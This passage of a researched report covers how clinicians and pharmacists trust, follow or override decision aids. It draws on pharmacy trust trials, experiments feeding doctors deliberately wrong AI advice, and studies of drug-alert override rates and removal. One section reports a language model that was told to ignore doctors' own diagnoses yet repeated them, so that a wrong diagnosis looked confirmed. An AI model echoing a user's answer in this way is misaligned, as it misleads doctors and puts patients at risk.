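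The difference in that result is small, and the paper's labels for the two kinds of error may also be swapped. Each pharmacist should have seen 16 false rejections with each design, or about 800 in total per design. The paper's breakdown by error type lists only 76 and 90 false rejections for the two designs, and about 800 misses for each. If the labels are swapped, the highlighted result is about misses. Combining both kinds of error avoids this problem, provided that the paper's averages and counts are correctly paired. With the errors combined, trust fell by about 13 points per error with advice from the start and about 10 with advice only on disagreement, which is the opposite of the highlighted result.

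Kim and colleagues also found that trust changed more when the aid interrupted (15.8 points) than when it agreed and did not interrupt (2.8 points). But the aid was wrong 81% of the time when it interrupted, compared with about 1% when it did not. The comparison is therefore largely between wrong and right advice, and is weak evidence about the effect of interruption itself. The researchers treat it as exploratory because the pharmacists' answers determined when the aid interrupted.

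That 81% does reveal a weakness of the design. Pharmacists are usually right, so when an imperfect aid disagrees with them, the aid is often wrong. But when the aid correctly rejects a bottle that the pharmacist has already rejected, it gives her no sign. She therefore sees most of its mistakes but few of its successes, and could reasonably come to think it much worse than it is.

The trust paper does not show whether the interruptions prevented errors. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2024), lists trust, decision accuracy and reaction time among the main outcomes.

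### How accurate an aid must be to keep its trust

Across the second trial, trust moved by an average of 2.98 points after a correct prediction and 15.80 after a wrong one. One error therefore outweighed about five correct predictions. If every correct prediction raised trust by the first amount and every wrong one lowered it by the second, trust would stay level when

p × 2.98 = (1 − p) × 15.80,

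where p is the aid's accuracy. This gives p = 0.84. On these averages, trust would rise with an aid that was right more than 84% of the time and fall with one that was right less often.

This is only a rough guide. At the trial's accuracy of 79%, the same averages imply that trust would fall by almost one point per bottle, or nearly the whole scale over 100 bottles. One reason for this implausible result is that the averages seem to count changes in both directions, including rises in trust after an error. The paper's signed averages, pooled across designs and error types, are a rise of 1.9 points when the aid was right and a fall of 11.7 when it was wrong. With those figures, gains and losses in trust would balance at an accuracy of about 86%.

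Each successive error also moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. If that decline was steady over the 21 errors in a block of 100 bottles, the first error moved trust by about 20 points and the last by about 12. The counting models also predict a decline, but for someone who weighted errors and successes equally, they would predict a change far smaller than 12 points after 20 earlier errors. Either pharmacists gave errors extra weight or their ratings partly described how they felt about the most recent bottle.

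### An ordinary day with a better aid

A working pharmacy would not install an aid that was wrong on one bottle in five. Suppose instead that a pharmacy fills 300 bottles a day, 1% of them incorrectly, and uses an aid that is right about 98.5% of misfilled bottles and 98.5% of correctly filled ones. Three bottles a day would be misfilled, and the aid would miss about one every 22 days. It would also raise about 4.5 false alarms a day.

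These inputs are assumptions. Lester and colleagues cite an average of 1,215 prescriptions a week for a US community pharmacy, so a pharmacy filling 300 a day is busy. The 98.5% comes from the network's accuracy in naming the drug in a photograph, which isn't quite the same as its accuracy in accepting and rejecting bottles. The share of bottles misfilled before the pharmacist's check is harder to estimate, because published dispensing error rates include mistakes that a photograph of pills can't show, such as wrong labels.

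With this aid, the pharmacist would see an error about once every 67 bottles rather than once every five. Going by the trial's averages, five or six correct predictions restore the trust lost after one error, so her trust would recover long before the next. Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that rare errors may be more striking, which could make trust fall further after each one. Even if trust fell twice as far, the correct predictions between errors would be more than enough to restore it.

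That calculation assumes that she gives the aid credit for every green tick. She may not, because she already expects a tick on a correctly filled bottle. She will see about seven red crosses a day and find that only three are right. If she judges the aid by those alone, its success rate is 40%, far below the 84% at which trust stayed level. She could then trust the aid's approvals highly but put very little trust in its warnings, which are the part that protects patients.

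The warnings would look even less reliable in the design where the aid appears only when it disagrees with the pharmacist. Suppose she would catch 81% of misfills by herself, as in the first trial, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. Of the three misfills a day, the aid would alert her only to those she had accepted, about one every two days. It would still warn her about more than four good bottles a day. Only about one in nine warnings about bottles she had accepted would be right, compared with four in ten red crosses in the other design, although the software would be equally accurate in both.

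The first trial also suggests that our pharmacist would pass more misfilled bottles by overriding correct warnings than by failing to catch the aid's misses. Pharmacists in the trial overrode between 4% and 8% of correct rejections. At that rate, she would dismiss a correct warning and pass a misfilled bottle once every four to nine days. The aid would miss a misfill once every 22 days, but she would catch most of those herself, so one would get past both of them only once every three or four months. In a real pharmacy she could open the bottle before overriding, which should prevent many of the wrong overrides. But a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms than in the trial, so she would also have more reason to doubt them.

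To reduce this risk, a pharmacy could ask her to open the bottle before she overrides a red cross. At seven red crosses a day and a minute for each, that would take about seven minutes a day. She could still reject the advice, but she would have better evidence than a photograph. None of the Michigan trials tested such a rule.

### What the trials could not measure

The pharmacists did simulated work, with no queue, no telephone and no patient who might be harmed. Feedback after every aided bottle revealed misses that they would often not notice at work. Rating their trust 100 times in a row may also have made them pay more attention to the aid's errors than they normally would.

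The trust papers did not test whether a fall in trust changed what pharmacists did on the next bottle. A pharmacist who rated the aid at 80 before a false alarm and 60 after might have followed its next warning just as readily. Kim and colleagues (2026) name this as a limitation and call for research that links trust ratings to later decisions.

Pharmacists in these trials could not mute the warnings or switch the aid off. They had to finish all 100 bottles however little they trusted it, and the trials ended before they could choose whether to use it the next day. The closest they could come to abandoning the aid was to stop looking at it, but across the first trial, about a fifth to a quarter of their looks still went to its display.

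## Experiments with doctors given wrong advice

The pharmacists in the Michigan trials got immediate feedback, but a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion on a mammogram may not find out for a year, if ever, and until then has no reason to trust the software less. To measure the harm from such unnoticed errors, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

### Wrong advice on scans and X-rays

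Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. By the counting method, ten correct answers in a row raise an observer's estimate of accuracy from 0.50 to 0.92, so the radiologists had reasonable grounds to trust the suggestions when the first error came.

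The trade outlet DOTmed reported on a chest X-ray experiment that also compared right and wrong advice. Some doctors saw local explanations, which are about the image at hand, and others saw global ones, which describe how the AI reaches its diagnoses in general.

| Task and group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms, inexperienced readers** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
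| **Mammograms, moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Mammograms, very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| **Chest X-rays, local explanations** | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| **Chest X-rays, global explanations** | 85.3% | 26.1% |

More experienced mammogram readers were less affected, but even the very experienced did 37 points worse with wrong advice than with right advice. These figures don't show how the same doctors would have done without advice, so part of each gap may exist because right advice helped rather than because wrong advice hurt.

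Doctors can also choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still make the right decision about the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, early-stage radiology residents who received correct advice on malignant cases chose the correct category only 44% of the time but the correct management 92% of the time. Misleading advice nearly halved these residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same.

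In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

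Each level had only three readers, and all of these errors were false alarms, which experts can check and dismiss more easily than they can notice something the aid missed.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested optional advice, unlike the experiments on images, in which the advice appeared whether or not the doctor wanted it. In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

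Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Half of the second group's advice was sound, so the effect of a single bad recommendation was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

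NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those participants, their loss was closer to 40 points. These estimates are rough because a doctor who spotted one error may have then doubted good advice. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

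Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often this happens by running the AI in the background of some consultations and hiding its suggestions. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was shown, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden.

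The difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, it means doctors would have made most of the errors that looked like obedience to wrong advice even without the AI, because they also misjudged the cases it got wrong. The Pakistani trial used deliberate errors, which doctors working alone may have been less likely to make.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial of 72 doctors with AI training, tested a way to make the errors easier to notice. Three of six ChatGPT recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

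That is encouraging, but errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to catch than errors a model makes on its own. A case that misleads one language model may mislead the others too. Doctors would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, much as pharmacists saw a histogram showing high certainty when the aid approved the wrong drug.

### Whether explanations expose an error

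An explanation might let a doctor see that the AI's reasoning is faulty. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians diagnosing the cause of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. According to the University of Michigan, explanations revealed bad advice less well than regulators hope. Jabbour said this was because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

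Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the gains and losses separately. In their experiment, 257 medical students made 15 diagnoses each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox, but the explanations still helped on balance, by

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

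If the two effects stayed the same size, the explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. The objection to them is that a persuasive case for the wrong diagnosis could do more harm than several small improvements do good, and an average over all diagnoses hides that. The chest X-ray results fit the same pattern. Local explanations led to higher accuracy than global ones when the AI was right and slightly lower accuracy when it was wrong.

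Some experiments find doctors harder to mislead. In a skin disease study described in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong advice did not mislead primary care clinicians, who did best with a prediction and no explanation. Lay people trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the same contrast. Explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

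The type of explanation may also matter. Preliminary results from 202 medical experts in *The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis* (Aslan, 2024) favour explanations that show how much each feature of the case contributed to the AI's answer. A doctor can check such a list against the patient more easily than a fluent paragraph.

### After the error comes to light

Few experiments show doctors an AI's mistake and then record whether they keep using it. In *Mitigating Discontinuance in Medical AI Systems*, Aslan, Greve and Kolbe (2024) did this online with 227 medical experts and found that explanations made them less likely to stop using the system after a mistake. The study is unusually relevant to an off switch because it measured whether experts actually stopped using the system, rather than how they rated their trust in it.

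Fewer people leaving is a good result only if the system gives good advice. In the soldier experiments, explaining an aid's errors to students raised their reliance on it even when that reliance wasn't warranted, and the same could happen here. Explanations might make a poor system's wrong advice more convincing and also keep doctors using the system after they have seen an error.

Some errors show up only as a pattern across many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered.

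The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, the label led to about five fewer recoveries per 30 patients in the second group. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. They also rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale.

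The doctors left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. But this can only partly explain why they thought the drug worked. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. The doctors left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, and most of those got better. They still rated the useless drug's effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the "highly sensitive" group.

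Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, the doctors had no other information about the patients, and clinicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told the doctors that the AI had made a mistake. The experiments therefore show how an error can go unnoticed even when doctors get feedback on every patient, rather than how doctors respond to an error they recognise.

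Recognised errors may have lasting effects. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, recorded participants' earlier use of computer-aided detection. A senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with such systems and might distrust AI as a result. This is one person's impression, but it concerns years of practice, which no experiment in this section covers.

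### Advice before or after the doctor's own diagnosis

If doctors follow wrong advice because it shapes their first impression, withholding advice until they have made a diagnosis might help. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* tested this with physicians who thought aloud. Those who received AI advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it together with the case, and then those who received none. The physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling right advice from wrong and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

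Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, got a less hopeful result from 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own answers. Those eight then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

Seeing the flags first made radiologists agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings experts agree about most, radiologists who saw the flags first were 96% accurate when the AI was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who judged first. There were too few participants for either difference to be reliable.

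A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that it was usually sensible for the eight radiologists to reject the AI's flags rather than revise their answers. An expert panel judged by majority vote that about 7% of the possible findings were present. The radiologists missed 17% of these, or roughly 1.2% of all answers, and they rejected an AI flag in about 4% of all answers. So at most three in ten of the rejected flags can have been correct.

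The radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged in about 7% of all answers. The AI missed 18% of the findings present, again about 1.2% of all answers, so at most one in five of the radiologists' extra findings can have been real by the panel's standard. Yet only 18 of the 70 changes withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged, while 47 added one that it had. The panel's vote is an imperfect standard, since a finding that only a minority of experts see may still be there.

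Doctors can still be willing to change a diagnosis they made before seeing an AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors also judged each image first, and they accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 disagreements. Otology professors accepted it 66% of the time and junior residents 80%. The AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements, and the doctors' first answers were wrong in at least 384 of 1,300 cases, so these doctors had much more to gain by changing their minds than the radiologists did by accepting flags.

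The tasks also required different amounts of thought about each disagreement. The ear doctors chose one main diagnosis per image, while the radiologists had 33 answers to review, most of them "no", and saw only a flag and a confidence score. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* could engage with the AI's reasoning and had to think aloud. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), a study of 80 physicians, traced many wrong decisions to physicians failing to monitor their own reasoning or the AI's. Thinking aloud may prompt that monitoring. If so, the benefit would be smaller in clinics where doctors don't have to do so.

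Diagnosing before seeing the advice could therefore help by making doctors study the case properly, which improves the diagnosis even if they never revise it. It could also give them something to compare with the advice, but this helps only if they are willing to reconsider their diagnosis.

Showing the advice later may also make the aid less welcome. Fogliato's radiologists called the AI useful for 36% of images when they saw its flags first and 17% when they saw them afterwards. The gap grew from under 10 percentage points on the first five images to about 30 on the last five. *The Devil's Advocate*, on an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, suggests a reason: late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity. Among the Michigan pharmacists, however, timing made little difference to trust overall.

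When doctors use a language model, the order in which they and the model answer can affect the model's answer too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without it, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. In the second-opinion version, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, so those answers could influence the model's.

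In a sample of 29 cases from each version, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. The model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis could therefore see the model repeat it and take that as confirmation. Hospitals could avoid this by having the software record its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hiding that answer until the doctor has given one.

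### What the power to reject advice can do

A doctor rejects advice only when something seems wrong with it, so a doctor who makes the same mistake as the AI has no reason to reject its advice. Rosenbacke (2025) calls this a false confirmation error and notes that research has largely ignored it. Switching off the AI would not prevent the mistake, because the doctor would have made it alone, as happened in 40% of the primary care consultations where the wrong suggestion was hidden. The AI does harm in these cases because its agreement may stop the doctor from asking a colleague or ordering another test.

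Being able to reject advice helps most when a doctor has the right diagnosis and the AI contradicts it, but only if the doctor trusts that diagnosis enough to keep it. In most of these experiments, experienced readers kept their correct diagnoses more often than beginners did. In the ear study, doctors changed 13 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after the AI contradicted them.

Rejecting advice more often would not necessarily make patients safer. The ear doctors rejected the AI's answer 104 times, and their final diagnosis was wrong in 71 of those cases. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* draws the conclusion in its title from a study of head CT scans. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of all advice would prevent some errors of the kind Dratsch and colleagues provoked, but it would also lead doctors to ignore more good advice.

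An off switch offers even less protection against errors that the user can't see, because a doctor who doesn't know about an error has no reason to turn the aid off. Pooled records can reveal some of these errors. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, a table of recoveries by label and treatment would have exposed the useless labels, but each doctor saw the patients one at a time.

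## Overriding and muting drug-safety alerts in daily use

Doctors and pharmacists have worked with drug-safety alerts for decades, so hospital logs hold millions of decisions to follow or dismiss a decision aid. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Van der Sijs (2009) traces her research on these alerts to the electronic prescribing project she led at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. Doctors there complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often dismissed them unread. She wanted to know why, and whether the hospital could safely turn some alerts off.

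### How an interaction alert works

An interaction alert warns that two drugs may be harmful together. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares the new drug with each drug on the patient's current list. If a pair appears in its database of known interactions, a window interrupts the doctor and shows the names of both drugs, the possible harm and a recommendation, such as measuring a drug's level in the blood. In the Rotterdam system, the doctor could cancel the new prescription, stop the old drug or override the alert without giving a reason.

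The database describes pairs of drugs, but the danger often depends on the patient. Potassium supplements can be dangerous with a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, yet doctors combine the two on purpose when a patient's potassium is low. The Rotterdam software could not use laboratory results, so it issued the same alert whether the patient's potassium was low or high.

Some alerts are about drugs the patient never takes together. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes software that warned about two blood thinners if doctors had prescribed both within 14 days, even when the prescriptions did not overlap. One US pharmacy system counted expired prescriptions as current, so it warned pharmacists about duplicates of drugs patients had stopped taking.

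### Override rates since 2006

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. The main exception was alerts for serious overdoses; doctors overrode about a quarter of those.

Later studies report override rates in the same range. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that staff at ten US healthcare organisations overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts in 2016, with rates at individual sites ranging from 65% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the published studies of interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%. Rates can be even higher for allergy alerts. *Identifying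 false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that staff overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023.

Pharmacists also override many alerts. At nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024, about 1,000 a day. Nearly two-thirds concerned food or duplicate drugs, and only 7% concerned interactions between drugs. Pharmacists typically overrode two alerts when reviewing a prescription, but one review had 89 overrides. The investigators collected only overridden alerts, so the override rate can't be calculated from these figures.

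### Losing attention without a dramatic failure

The experiments in earlier sections tested how people react to one error or a short series of them, but people can also stop reading alerts without a memorable error. Suppose a new doctor uses the counting method to estimate the chance that an alert will be useful, starting from one half. One useless alert lowers her estimate to 0.33, ten in a row lower it to 0.08, and a hundred lower it to 0.01. The hundredth alert changes her estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so she could not name the alert that made her stop reading.

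Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less and less attention to warnings because most of them have proved unhelpful. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick, shallow processing. The same review reports that UK nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift felt less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts, which could explain part of the difference. At one hospital in the 2006 review, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from about half to three-quarters over five years, which is also consistent with fatigue.

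But people lose interest in some alerts more than others. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) includes a study of intensive care units at a Boston hospital where staff overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Staff seem to have trusted one kind of alert and not the other, which Lee and See call functional specificity. General exhaustion can't easily explain the gap. About half of the overridden kidney alerts that the investigators examined concerned potassium and magnesium, and the investigators considered those alerts clinically insignificant.

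A doctor who dismisses a whole class of alerts without reading them has effectively muted it, even if the hospital doesn't let her turn it off. This is worse than real muting because the windows still open and take up her time. It also hides the problem from managers, who see in the settings that the alerts are on.

### What the logs can't show about trust

Logs record what people did with an alert, not whether they believed the system would help them. In the hospital with the blood thinner alerts, doctors overrode 88.2% of alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, yet a survey found high satisfaction with the system. They may have tolerated many useless alerts because a few were useful. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against assuming that an override means fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

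The reasons people select when they override an alert are not much more informative. Wright and colleagues found 177 reasons across the ten organisations, each of which offered between 3 and 100. Three categories made up 78% of the reasons given: the user would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Half of the 177 reasons had nothing to do with interactions, often because a site used one list for every type of alert. Staff still selected these irrelevant reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", almost 85,000 times.

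In the nine US pharmacies, pharmacists chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons, for 89% of overrides. They chose "Inaccurate Warning" only 48 times, although many of the duplicate-drug alerts were about old prescriptions. Pharmacists may have clicked "Clinician Reviewed" because it came first, so the log is not good evidence that they found nearly all of the alerts accurate.

A user can override an alert and still follow its advice. In the data from Wright and colleagues, about 40% of the override reasons were promises to monitor the patient or take precautions, which many alerts recommend. In almost 12,000 cases, users agreed with the alert but overrode it, for example because they meant to stop the other drug. The log doesn't show whether users followed through. It also can't show learning, because a doctor who remembers an alert and never prescribes that pair of drugs again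 leaves no record of having relied on it.

### Overrides that harm patients

An override is appropriate if the alert doesn't apply to the patient, or if the patient needs the drugs despite the risk. Investigators usually ask pharmacists or doctors to judge this from the patient's records. In the Boston intensive care units, two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides from 2016 and 2017 and judged 82% of them appropriate. Among patients who received the drug, possible or definite harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

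Harm therefore followed inappropriate overrides at about six times the rate of appropriate ones. But appropriate overrides were much more common, so these rates imply that about three-quarters of the 56 cases of harm followed them. Better judgement would not necessarily have prevented those cases, because even the best choice of drug can cause side effects. In 52 of the 56 cases, the harm might have had another cause.

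Other studies also found that harm seldom follows an override. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, which identified seven cases of harm in its sample. In three studies in the 2006 review, harm followed between 2.3% and 6% of overrides. Two of the three assessed whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

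Estimates of the share of overrides that are unjustified range from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Hospitals use different alerts, and each team of investigators writes its own criteria for judging overrides. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

Doctors can override most alerts and still heed most of the ones that matter. In the hospital with the blood thinner alerts, pharmacists recommended a change after 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. If those were the only wrong ones they reviewed, the reviewed overrides were typical, and doctors were right whenever they accepted an alert, then doctors rightly accepted about 12 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode about 3. They would have heeded about four-fifths of the alerts that mattered.

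*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that primary care doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011, and that reviewers judged 32% of a sample of those overrides inappropriate. On the same assumptions, these doctors rightly accepted 40 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode 19, so they heeded about two-thirds of the alerts that mattered. The primary care doctors had the lower override rate but seem to have missed more of these alerts. The comparison is rough, partly because the hospital's pharmacists had overridden most alerts of the two most common types and may have judged overrides too leniently.

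### Which alerts could a hospital turn off?

If most overrides are justified, a hospital might start by turning off the alerts that people override most. Van der Sijs, Aarts, van Gelder and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, tested whether the people who worked with the Rotterdam alerts could agree on which ones to remove. The researchers selected 24 common alert types, which accounted for 72% of the 1,963 interaction alerts that doctors there overrode in October 2005.

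Researchers showed the alerts to six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists. For each alert, they asked whether the hospital could turn it off everywhere without making patients less safe, and why. They then showed the alert's full text and asked again, which changed only 14 of the 576 answers.

The table, from van der Sijs's thesis, shows how many people in each group of six would have turned off certain alerts, including the three with the most support for turning them off.

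| Alert | Internists | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selective beta-blocker and insulin** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| **Blood thinner and certain heart rhythm drugs** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| **Beta-blocker and anti-inflammatory painkiller** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| **Potassium and potassium-saving diuretic** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| **Tacrolimus (a transplant drug) and drugs that raise its level** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

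No alert had everyone's support for removal, and the most votes any alert received was 13 out of 24. Across all 24 alerts, pharmacists favoured removal in 44% of their answers, internists in 29%, cardiologists in 24% and surgeons in 3%. Six of the 18 doctors would not have turned off any alert for the whole hospital. This surprised the researchers, who had begun the study because doctors complained so often. One internist would rather have "a bit too many alerts than too few".

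The most common reasons for removing an alert were that doctors already knew about the interaction, monitored its effects anyway, didn't consider it serious, or combined the drugs on purpose. Each reason could be true in one department but not in another. Internists and cardiologists wanted to remove the potassium alerts because they measured potassium routinely. Surgeons, who admitted that they didn't routinely measure it, wanted to keep the alerts. Cardiologists sometimes combine a beta-blocker with verapamil to slow the heart, but the same combination could harm another doctor's patient.

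Some of the reasons were also doubtful on safety grounds. Several people wanted to remove an alert because they never acted on it, which could equally mean they were ignoring good advice. Votes for removal rose with the number of overrides but were unrelated to the interaction's official severity rating. Residents, who were still in training, wanted to remove more alerts than specialists did.

Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that turning off interaction alerts for the whole hospital was not feasible, and suggested research on muting them by specialty or level of knowledge. Internists agreed on four alerts they could do without in their own specialty, and muting these would have removed 19% of the alerts they overrode. Muting alerts for experts still carries a risk, because experts make slips. The researchers cite a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying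 out a sound plan badly, when doctors were busy or interrupted.

The study shows that the staff disagreed about removing alerts, but because the hospital turned none off, it doesn't show that removal would have harmed anyone. Near-unanimity is also a demanding standard, and keeping an alert has drawbacks. If the tacrolimus alert is the 27th window of the day, the doctor may dismiss it with the rest.

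### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

Removing an alert does harm only if the alert was preventing harm. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts in pharmacies, describes a study in which pharmacists dispensed eight dangerous pairs of drugs 31% less often after alerts for those pairs began. However, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls the effect of such software on patients' health unproven.

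The best evidence on removing alerts comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units in 2018 and 2019. The units switched, one at a time and in random order, to a shorter list of alerts. A national panel of doctors and pharmacists had drawn up the list and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts clinically relevant. The software showed alerts for high-risk drug combinations and hid the rest.

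After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the number of high-risk combinations that patients received fell by 12% (plausible range 5% to 18%). Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when they could not avoid such a combination, and that stays in intensive care became shorter. Showing fewer alerts therefore seems to have made patients safer, but the 12% doesn't measure the effect of removing alerts alone, because four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial and gained them during it.

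The Boston hospital made the opposite change in 2015, when it switched from software it had tuned for years to a commercial system. Alerts rose about fivefold, and staff overrode a larger share of some types. The new system also showed alerts later in the ordering process, so the loss of tuning may not have been the only cause.

Hospitals can also keep the less serious alerts but make them less intrusive. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals. Doctors accepted all of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose system ranked alerts by severity, and 34% at the other. The 100% rate may mean that doctors couldn't refuse those alerts. Severity labels alone may not help. When van der Sijs added them to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more alerts.

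Another approach is to show alerts only on request. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a hospital where several kinds of alert appeared only when doctors pressed a button to check a patient's prescriptions. This ended the interruptions, but many of the alerts were still irrelevant to the patient, so doctors had little reason to press the button.

Small corrections can remove many alerts without muting a whole class. Researchers who studied the nine US pharmacies proposed that duplicate-drug alerts ignore prescriptions more than about 120 days old. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, a Saudi study, estimated that making 14 such refinements and removing four alerts would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. Neither study had tested its proposed changes.

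### Filters that learn from past data

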